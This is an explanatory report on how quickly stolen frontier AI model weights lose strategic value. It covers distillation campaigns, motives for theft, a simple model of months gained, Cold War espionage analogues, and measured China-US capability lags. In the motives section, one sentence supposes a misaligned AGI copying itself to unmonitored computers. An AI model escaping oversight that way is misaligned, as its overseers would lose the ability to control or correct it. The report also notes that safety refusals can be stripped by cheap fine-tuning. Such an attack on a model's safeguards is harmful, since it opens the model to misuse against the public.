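# How quickly stolen frontier AI model weights lose their strategic value

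## What does a rival get when it steals a model's weights?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, which encode what the model can do, so anyone with a copy can run the model. Few organisations can afford to build a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time. A rival that stole such a model's weights would gain a capability it would otherwise have developed later on its own.

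Analysts disagree about how much stolen weights are worth to a rival and how long that value lasts. Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes AGI as AI "as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields". People who expect AGI within a few years tend to think that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Gradualists expect AI's effects to build up over decades as businesses and governments adopt it, and they see the thief's advantage as brief. Both positions depend on what the thief gets by stealing the weights.

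### Why training costs so much more than use

A language model produces text by arithmetic. It takes the user's words as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and combines them with its weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the string and repeats the calculation. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Developers then feed in trillions of words, repeatedly measuring how badly the model predicts each next token and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training, on curated examples and ratings, make the model a useful assistant and teach it to decline dangerous requests. After that, the weights stay fixed, and running the model, which engineers call inference, only reads them.

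A rival that steals a model's weights avoids the expense and research needed to train the model. RAND (2024), in a study of how AI companies could protect their weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of inference below half a cent per thousand tokens, so the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of use. Newer models overtook these long ago, but training still costs far more than use. Toner estimates that today's leading models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, on top of months of research by a world-class team. The thief would have to copy a file that she estimates at several terabytes, and she calls this "non-trivial but possible".

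According to RAND, the thief still needs computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights. Computing power may be a constraint for a rival short of chips. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and many employees need to know it. A thief who lacked the architecture might also work it out from the structure of the weights.

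A rival that has the weights is also free of the developer's control. Ordinary customers reach a frontier model through the developer's servers, usually over an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer can log and filter those requests and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. It can do none of this to a thief who runs the weights on its own machines, because it never receives the thief's requests. An intelligence service could also give the model classified documents that it would be unlikely to send to a foreign company.

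A stolen model still tends to refuse dangerous requests, because that tendency is stored in its weights. But the thief can remove it by fine-tuning the model, which means briefly continuing its training on examples in which it complies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the price of removing the safeguards from a recent model by the Chinese developer Zhipu at "a few thousand dollars in compute". Zhipu publishes that model's weights for anyone to download, but a thief could fine-tune stolen weights in the same way. The price might be higher for a bigger model, but it would still be tiny compared with the cost of training one. The developer also cannot recall the stolen copy or shut it down.

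### Weights, algorithmic secrets and outputs

AI companies also have algorithmic secrets worth stealing. These are the unpublished methods a company uses to design and train its models: the architecture, the sequence of training steps, practical know-how and new research ideas. Toner points out that such a secret may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers who change jobs often carry secrets to other companies and countries. A rival that obtains one still needs chips, data and months of training to produce a working model, but it can apply the knowledge to its later models as well.

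A rival that steals a model's weights gets the full capability at once but learns little about how to produce it again. The weights are the end result of training. They contain no record of the order of the training steps or the experiments that failed, and at best a partial trace of the data. The rival can modify the model and build on it, as Toner notes, but building a successor from scratch would take methods that the weights do not supply.

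In distillation, a rival puts questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which requires no break-in. The rival learns only how the stronger model responds to the questions it asked, and it needs its own model and a training run to use the answers. Distillation can speed up parts of that work or let the rival skip them, but in Toner's words it "cannot be used to 'steal' an AI model wholesale". The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memorandum that foreign actors cannot replicate the full capabilities of US models this way, and instead make similar models to sell more cheaply.

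Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can query. If a developer keeps its best model for internal use, a rival cannot collect its outputs and can get the model only by stealing its weights.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, names six Chinese firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies state that these firms have extracted billions of tokens from US frontier models over millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that this shortened their development times and cut their training costs. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities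 from American models, CISA warns* adds, from the same advisory, that by mid-2026 Z.AI was using outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' step-by-step reasoning. When the Kratsios memorandum appeared, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the US claims groundless, as reported in The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*.

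These firms practise distillation, but it is less clear how much they have gained from it. The agencies call it the core of the firms' development strategy. Toner, who testified five months earlier and relied on public information, thought it unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason that Chinese developers follow so closely behind American ones, and she described their scientists as "genuinely innovative". The agencies may have seen evidence that she had not, but the reason they give in the advisory is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is evidence of effort more than of benefit. Some of their details are also doubtful. They list GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but they date R1 to early 2025. Later versions of R1 and V3 may explain the mismatch, but the agencies do not mention any.

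A rival can use distillation instead of stealing weights. Stolen weights add little if distillation already brings the rival close to the frontier, but a great deal if it supplies only some useful training data.

### Motives for a theft

Dave Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which he calls hastily written, lists the reasons an attacker might have and assesses each one. It relies on reasoning without data, but it distinguishes between motives that sound alike.

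He rejects the most obvious commercial motive, selling access to the stolen model, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to undercut OpenAI on price. He allows one exception, an unreleased model that offers better value than anything on the market. Even then, he expects that the robbed developer would release its own best model and win on cost, unless corporate bureaucracy slowed it down. Selling access would also expose the thief. A developer can train a model to react in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then enter the passphrase into a suspicious service and check the response.

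His argument about price assumes that the thief and the developer compete for the same customers, which is not true everywhere. US companies restrict access to their models by region, which is why the Chinese firms in the advisory went through intermediaries. A thief selling the stolen model inside China would compete mainly with other Chinese models, many of them free to download, so its margin would depend on how much better the stolen model was than those.

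Banerjee also expects an attacker to learn little about methods from the weights, which he thinks reveal the architecture "but not much else". The exception would be a model that had absorbed its developer's secrets, for instance by training on internal company documents, because a thief could then extract them by questioning the model. A commenter on the post doubted this because the methods behind current models are probably not in their training data. Banerjee adds that an attacker able to take the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets too. If so, an estimate of what the weights alone are worth would understate the value of the whole theft.

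Banerjee supposes that another government might pay a thief $100 million or more for stolen weights, but he doubts they are worth that much. He assumes that only countries racing towards AGI would be interested. The buyer would have as much trouble as the thief in making money from the model or learning methods from it, and if open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months, the buyer could wait and download something nearly as good for free. That gap can be measured, and the argument for waiting weakens if it grows.

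He does not apply this discount to misuse. An attacker could remove the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development without needing customers or insight into training methods.

The motive Banerjee connects most closely with competition between states is early access to an unreleased model. He sees "decent value" in this if the model speeds up AI research. In his example, OpenAI uses an imaginary GPT-8 internally to make its AI research five times faster. A lagging country that stole the model could speed up its own research by the same factor and might leap ahead. Without such a speed-up, he thinks the theft may not be worth much, especially since AI companies would tighten security afterwards and the attacker might get only one chance. But he adds that security is hard, so there may well be many chances.

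Activists devoted to open-source software might publish a stolen model on principle, though Banerjee considers this very unlikely unless attacking computer systems becomes much easier than defending them. Governments would have little reason to publish one, since revealing the theft would harm them diplomatically. Banerjee also lists a case with no human thief, in which a misaligned AGI copies itself to computers that nobody monitors.

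### Known thefts

Few cases of stolen weights are publicly known. By 2024, RAND counted one certain case and one arguable case in which a leading model leaked and could not be recovered. It cited press reports about a Meta language model that leaked online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. These cases show that weights can escape a company's control, but they offer little guide to what a government would do with a frontier model it held secretly.

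Toner's examples of theft involve parts of the business other than model weights. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, guilty of taking large volumes of confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April 2026 hackers seized four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US developers.

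Members of Congress have been asking AI companies about espionage and the theft of model weights. On 29 April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine companies to ask how they detect and guard against Chinese espionage (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). On 30 September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of their defences, Alexandra Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of her Reuters story. Khanna warned that a single theft by China could wipe out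 the American lead in AI. Alper noted that many cases of distillation have been reported, but few cases are known in which malicious actors stole weights.

That short list is weak evidence that thefts are rare. A government that ran a stolen model on its own computers would leave no public trace, and the developer might not notice the loss or might choose not to announce it. Loose language, however, makes theft of weights sound more common than the record supports. The chairmen who signed the foreword to the House report write that Beijing is using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap, but they are describing the harvesting of outputs.

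### Strategic value

The strategic value of stolen weights on a given date is what the rival can do with them that it could not do without them. Without them, it would still have its own best model, the open-weight models it can download, the foreign models it can reach through ordinary or disguised accounts, and whatever it has already gained from distillation.

On this definition, a model's training cost is a poor guide to its value to a thief. A model that cost $200 million has almost no strategic value to a rival that already has one as good, even if the theft badly hurts the company that paid for it. It matters more whether the developer has released the model. If customers can already use it, the rival may be able to do much of the same work through an account, and the theft adds secrecy, freedom from safeguards and the ability to train the model further. If the model is unreleased,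 the theft also gives the rival the capability itself. The value of the stolen weights falls over time because they do not improve while the rival's alternatives do.

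## How are the months gained by a theft counted?

Stolen weights begin to lose value immediately, but how long they stay useful depends on what the rival wants them for. The robbed developer and its competitors keep building better models, the rival's own laboratories improve, and eventually someone publishes an open-weight model as good as the stolen one. These developments come at different times, and each ends a different kind of advantage.

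### Three clocks

For a rival that wants to match the leader, a stolen model's value depends on the leader's next models. If the rival sells access to the stolen model, it competes with whatever the robbed developer releases next. The leader's next models also matter when one side's AI works against the other's, as when one government's hackers attack networks that another government's AI defends. In such a contest, a model that was the best in the world in January may be much less useful by June, even if the rival could not have built anything close to it.

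When a stolen model lets a rival do work it could not otherwise do, the theft gains at most the time the rival would have needed to build a model that does the work equally well. A weapons laboratory that uses a stolen model to write simulation code gets the same help from it whether or not a better model exists elsewhere. If the rival would have needed six months to build a model that writes the code just as well, the theft brought the work forward by at most six months.

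The release of an equally good open-weight model matters most to a thief or buyer with no laboratory of its own, such as a criminal group or a small state. Such a thief or buyer might never develop an equal itself, so its advantage lasts until it could have downloaded one for free. The release also ends exclusivity by giving everyone else the capability. For a country with strong laboratories, the gain ends when it develops its own equal or when one is released publicly, whichever comes first. The two dates may nearly coincide in a country whose companies publish their best models, as Zhipu does in China.

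### A simple model of the gain

A first estimate needs only three quantities. The lag, L, is the number of months the rival would need to match the stolen model through its own work. The set-up delay, d, is the number of months the rival takes after the theft to put the stolen model to productive use. The pace of progress, g, is the number of points that both sides gain each month on some scale of capability, such as a combined score on many tests. Researchers estimate L and g by comparing the scores of models from different developers and countries.

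On the day of the theft, the rival's own best model stands gL points below the stolen one, because L months of progress at g points a month separate them. After t months the rival's own models have gained gt points, while the stolen model has stayed where it was. Its advantage over them is then

g(L − t)

points. This reaches zero at month L. The rival cannot use the stolen model before month d, so the window of use lasts L − d months. The advantage is g(L − d) points when the window opens and falls in a straight line to nothing. Adding it up over the whole window gives the area of a triangle:

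g(L − d)² / 2

The result comes in point-months. One point-month is an advantage of one point held for one month.

Suppose, for illustration, that both sides gain 1.2 points a month and that set-up takes one month. If the rival lags by 6.5 months, the window lasts 5.5 months, the advantage starts at 6.6 points and the total is about 18 point-months. If the rival lags by four months, the window lasts three months, the advantage starts at 3.6 points and the total is 5.4 point-months. The lag is 38% shorter in the second case, but the total is 70% smaller, because a shorter lag reduces both the window and the starting advantage.

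The same example, with the lag of 6.5 months, shows what happens to the rival's position against the leader:

| Months after the theft | Stolen model's lead over the rival's own best (points) | Leader's lead over the stolen model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 1 (set-up ends) | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| 6.5 | 0 | 7.8 |

The two leads always add up to 7.8 points, the gap between the leader's laboratories and the rival's. The theft does not change that gap. The rival draws level with the leader at first, then falls behind as the leader develops better models. After 6.5 months, the rival's own best model has caught up with the stolen one, and the rival is again 6.5 months behind the leader.

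Each extra month of set-up (d) reduces the rival's gain as much as a one-month shorter lag (L), because the formula depends only on L minus d. With a four-month lag, increasing set-up from one month to two cuts the gain from 5.4 point-months to 2.4. If the rival's own laboratories lag by 6.5 months but it could download an equally capable open-weight model after four, L becomes four months and the gain, with one month of set-up, is 5.4 point-months.

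The gain also depends on when the theft happens. Outsiders can usually count a lag only from a model's public release, so stealing a model h months before release adds h months to L. With a four-month lag, a theft three months before release gives a six-month window and a total gain of 21.6 point-months. That is four times the gain from stealing the same model on release day, and more than the gain from stealing a released model with a 6.5-month lag. A thief who took the model three months after release would finish setting it up just as the rival's own models caught up.

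Faster progress across the field could raise or lower the value of a theft. If both sides doubled their pace and the rival still lagged by 6.5 months, the total would double to about 36 point-months. But if the gap stayed at 7.8 points, the rival would close it in 3.25 months at the faster pace, and the total would fall to about 6 point-months. Predicting whether stolen weights will become more valuable therefore requires forecasting both how fast AI will progress and whether rivals will stay a fixed time or a fixed number of points behind.

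### What the formula leaves out

In practice, progress comes in jumps, and some developers improve faster than others. A rival that steals a model just after a big jump gains more than average. If the rival is improving faster than the leader, its own models overtake the stolen one sooner, and it ends up closer to the leader than it was before the theft.

The formula also assumes a single theft. A rival with lasting access could copy each new model and trail the leader by little more than the set-up delay. The stolen models would stay better than the rival's own for as long as the access lasted. The formula leaves out any effect of the stolen model on the rival's research. If the model helped the rival's researchers work faster, the rival's own models would improve faster too, and it might not fall back to its old position.

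The formula makes two more simplifications. It treats every point alike, although one point may let a model do something new while the next five change little. It also measures how good the model is but not how much of it the rival can run, which depends on chips.

Measuring the gain in money gives a different result. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which developers stop increasing the computing power they spend on training and spend far more on inference instead. A thief would then save only the cost of training an equal model, which Ord notes has been falling about fourfold a year as methods and chips improve. At that rate the value of the theft halves every six months but never quite reaches zero, whereas in the point-month count it does. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which Ord expects would cost much more than the avoided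 training if the thief used the model on the scale of today's leading models.

Ord's count suits a rival that could train an equal model but would rather not pay to. It is less useful for a rival that lacks the chips or knowledge to train one at any price, because the saved cost is then a poor measure of what the weights let that rival do.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

Nobody can yet check these counts against a stolen AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. But historians and economists have tried to work out how much states gained by stealing other technologies.

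The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, had given Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. To count the time espionage saved, one has to estimate when the Soviet project would have succeeded without it.

Estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet atomic bomb project run from one year to about two. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the work by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Dean was speaking long before Soviet records opened, so his range is only a rough guide. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for all the spies together. The historian David Holloway,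 who interviewed Soviet participants for his book *Stalin and the Bomb*, gave no figure in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018. He said that Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though he thought more slowly.

If the spies did save one to two years, the Soviet project would otherwise have taken five or six years after the American test instead of four, so espionage cut the lag by between a fifth and a third. A thief who runs a stolen frontier model removes the whole lag at first. Espionage did less for the Soviet Union because Fuchs supplied a design and measurements, which resemble algorithmic secrets more than weights, and the country still had to make the plutonium.

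That took most of the time. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, at first promised a bomb by 1947. Problems with the first production reactor then shut it down for a year, and the date slipped to 1949. By official figures, more than 600,000 people were working on the project in 1951, many of them mining or looking for uranium. At the end of the war, Soviet scientists had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany. Yulii Khariton, the chief weapon designer, told Holloway that Kurchatov thought this had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The bomb may not have come a full year sooner as a result, but the uranium may have helped about as much as Fuchs did by the low end of Dean's estimate.

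The Soviet case best illustrates the model's set-up delay. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on the MAUD report, in which British physicists concluded that a bomb was feasible. Moscow did not act on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a research project only in September 1942, and Kurchatov first read the report some weeks later. Even in 1945, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the American project but felt no urgency. Stalin made the bomb his top priority only after Hiroshima.

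A government that stole model weights could lose time in the same way. Its officials might fear that the developer had planted hidden behaviour in the model, or might not see how the model would be useful. But using the weights would require no mines or reactors, so a government that already had suitable chips and engineers could move much faster than Stalin's did.

The hydrogen bomb gives some idea of what happens to a lag after the thief has used what it stole. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for such a bomb, and the Soviet leadership set up two groups to investigate. Only one received the stolen material. Andrei Sakharov, a young physicist in the other group, produced the design that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. Holloway also believes that Soviet physicists worked out the more powerful two-stage design themselves. They tested it in November 1955, three years after the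 first American test of such a bomb. The Soviet lag was therefore four years for the atomic bomb and three for the two-stage hydrogen bomb. This roughly agrees with the model, in which a theft leaves the gap between the laboratories much as it was, though two weapons are a small sample.

### East German industry

The data are better for East Germany, because its foreign intelligence service kept a database of what its informants delivered. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Glitz and Meyersson used that database to estimate how much stolen technology narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany between 1970 and 1989. Their 2017 working paper describes the method in detail.

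The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information, each with keywords that Glitz and Meyersson matched to 16 industrial sectors. They calculated each sector's total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They then tested whether sectors that received more stolen information over three years, relative to their output, narrowed the productivity gap with their West German counterparts more over the next three. They controlled for each side's own research, measured by patent applications. As a check, they tested whether the same flow of information was also related to West Germany's productivity gap with other rich countries, and it was not.

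In the published version, they conclude that East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the espionage. The working paper gives a much smaller effect. It puts West German productivity in 1989 at 189% above East German, and estimates that this gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. By a simple conversion, East German productivity relative to West German would then have been only about 2% lower, though the two versions may average the sectors differently.

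The productivity figures can be converted very roughly into time. In the working paper's data, productivity in East German sectors grew about 4.6% every three years. At that pace, the smaller estimate equals nearly a year and a half of growth and the larger one about nine years. The two versions of the study therefore differ by a factor of six on the time gained, even though its records are unusually complete. Claims about how many months a theft of weights would gain are not based on any such records.

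Even continuous theft can gain little ground, as East German electronics shows. Electronics accounted for about two thirds of the information that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to a sector, yet in 1989 West German electronics was still about five times as productive as East German. Their working paper estimates that without espionage it would have been more than six times as productive.

Some of the findings bear on AI. A few high-quality items produced most of the return, and the weights of a frontier model would surely count as one. The return was also larger in sectors whose technology was closer to West Germany's. This counts against the simple model, in which a rival gains more the further behind it is. The return was probably smaller in backward sectors because they had less of the skill needed to use stolen know-how. Running a stolen model takes less skill than copying a factory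 process, so the effect may be weaker for weights. But a rival far behind the frontier would probably need longer to set the model up, which would offset some of the extra time it gained from the theft.

Espionage also displaced East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whom Glitz and Meyersson cite, considers the programme a failure for this reason, arguing that the secrecy it required clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson count it a success on balance because the stolen information still raised productivity. In the model, such displacement would leave a thief worse off than before the theft. If the rival in the earlier example, 6.5 months behind, let its own laboratories slow to half speed after the theft, they would need 13 months to match the stolen model. By then the rival would trail the leader by 13 months.

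Other parts of the East German case apply poorly to frontier model weights. Glitz and Meyersson assume that stolen knowledge hardly loses value with age, which is reasonable for a chemical process but not for a frontier model's weights. A Western trade embargo had also cut East Germany off from legal access to the technology, whereas a rival in AI can use open-weight models. And East German industry was slow to absorb what the spies brought in. Glitz and Meyersson's estimated effect was about a third smaller over one-year periods than over three-year ones.

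The victim's losses are a poor substitute for these estimates of the thief's gain. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examines 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against US firms, 80% of them for China's benefit. The revenue and research spending of the robbed firms fell by about 40% within five years, while firms that spies had targeted without success saw no such fall. US exports in the affected industries also fell by 40% over a decade. But the paper found no evidence that China's share of world exports in those industries rose, so the thieves had no visible gain to match the victims' losses. The revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend little on research, where firms live for years on established technology. Frontier AI developers spend heavily on research, and one that replaces its best model every few months would probably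 recover sooner from a theft.

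## How far behind are rivals now, and how quickly do they catch up?

In mid-2026, the best Chinese AI models scored about as well as American models that were three to eight months older, depending on who made the comparison and which tests they used. This gap is the best available evidence for the lag, L, which largely determines how much a thief gains. Analysts estimate the lag indirectly, by scoring models on a set of tasks and converting the scores into dates.

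### Turning scores into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way. The earlier example of a theft used the faster pace, which is about 1.2 points a month.

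A rival's lag on a given day is the time since the leader's best score was last no higher than the rival's. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, on 20 April 2026. The top score had been about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind at release. By late May it was more than six months behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until the rival releases a better model.

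Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI repeated this calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, comparing the best open-weight model with the best closed ones, and reported an average lag of four months. Their test was lenient. They recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up with an older closed model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

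They also measured the gap in points, which averaged 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress, and the interval runs from six months to nine. The seven-month figure suits the theft calculation better, because that calculation treats a stolen model as useful until the rival's own model scores as high, while the four-month figure ends the lag as soon as a tie is plausible.

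### Chinese models against American ones

Since 2023 every model at the top of the index has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025. Epoch's estimate for open-weight models over nearly the same period was only three months, although the two groups largely overlap because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The counting rule probably explains most of the difference, since the Chinese comparison treated two models as equal only if they scored within one point of each other. American companies such as Meta also published strong open-weight models in those years.

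All these averages look back from the rival's newest model. A thief cares about the opposite direction, which is how long the rival would take to match the model it has just stolen. Epoch's published scores give that figure for older models:

| American model | Release | First Chinese model to score as high | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A model from May 2024 | 14 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version | 7 |
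| o3 | April 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8 |

Each score has a margin of error of several points, so these lags are rough. If scores within one point count as equal, the last three lags shrink to between five and eight months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, reached a similar figure by another route. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and placed it level with GPT-5, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

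p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI fits the abilities to the results on all the tasks at once, then plots them against release dates and measures how many months separate the American trend line from the Chinese one. It reports ability on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better. On a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

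Two months later the lag was slightly shorter, at six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In the same month David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, put the lag at six and a half months in late 2026 "across dozens of AI tests", which it did not name.

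The theft calculation left open whether rivals stay a fixed number of months or a fixed number of points behind when progress speeds up. Epoch AI dates the last clear speed-up to April 2024, when the best score began rising 90% faster. Neither the lag in months nor the gap in points stayed fixed. The lag fell from 14 months for GPT-4 to between seven and nine for later models. The gap was at most about five points in June 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and a Chinese model had already matched GPT-4. By 2026 it had risen to about eight. One speed-up is not enough evidence to predict how the lag and the gap would change in another.

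### Why one model gets several lags

Within a few weeks of GLM-5.2's release, estimates of its lag ranged from 3.4 months to nearly seven. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated the shortest lag from GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older that GLM-5.2 matched on an index by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but four months behind in cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four months on short cyber tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks.

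The choice of tests explains much of this spread. DeepSeek's own published results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek's model solved 97% of the problems and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 92%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Scores barely distinguish the leading models on a test where they all exceed 90%. Developers can also train on a published test's questions or on similar ones. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, which makes its figure more trustworthy than one a developer chose for its own announcement.

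Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its own index. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and Epoch thinks a plausible reason is that their developers work harder at raising public scores. That would make Epoch's lag estimates too short.

Debate about the lag intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Fable 5 was barely a month old at the time. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that the lag was six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. However, when AISI and CAISI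 tested the model on writing exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, though it beat GLM-5.2, the news site The Decoder reported. CAISI cautioned that its score for Kimi K3's cyber ability rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. These results suggest that Kimi K3 was nearly level with the frontier at work that users can judge by looking at it, but well behind at work that either succeeds or fails.

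Later figures suggest that the lag did not vanish. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings, gives a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. It gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber ability in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Neither figure measures general ability after Kimi K3, so they cannot settle Fedasiuk's claim.

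Distillation can raise a model's test scores and make its measured lag look smaller than it is. A model trained on millions of a stronger model's answers may do well on questions like those its developer asked the stronger model, and poorly elsewhere. Exploit writing is a likely weak spot, because American companies restrict what their public models will do there, which would leave a distiller with few examples to copy. The Decoder offered distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor cyber results.

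But distillation can also close part of the real gap. 80,000 Hours cites one estimate that Chinese developers would be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, and another, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap. Together these imply a lag of 6.5 months, which matches the figure 80,000 Hours reports, though the match may only mean that the estimates share inputs. If the estimates are right, the value of stolen weights depends heavily on whether American companies can stop distillation. Assuming one month of set-up and the same pace of progress, lengthening the lag from 6.5 months to 13 would make a theft worth nearly five times as much in point-months.

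Unreleased models also distort the measurements. Epoch's index includes only models with enough public test results, and developers sometimes hold back their best ones for safety or commercial reasons. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025. Chinese developers matched it nine months after the release, which was 13 months after the announcement. A thief who took o3 in December would have had a 13-month lead over them, provided the December version was about as good as the released one.

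Rivals may hold models back too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may privately have models that are "really, really good" and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise. Such models would make the true lag shorter than public releases suggest. But a developer that kept a model secret would forgo the customers and attention that a release brings, and the top-ranked Chinese companies have mostly published their best work. Outsiders still cannot rule out a government project.

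### Cyber ability

Cyber ability is measured most closely because governments worry about its misuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

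AISI also ran models through simulated networks, in which each model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, which takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as an Anthropic model from seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or persistence.

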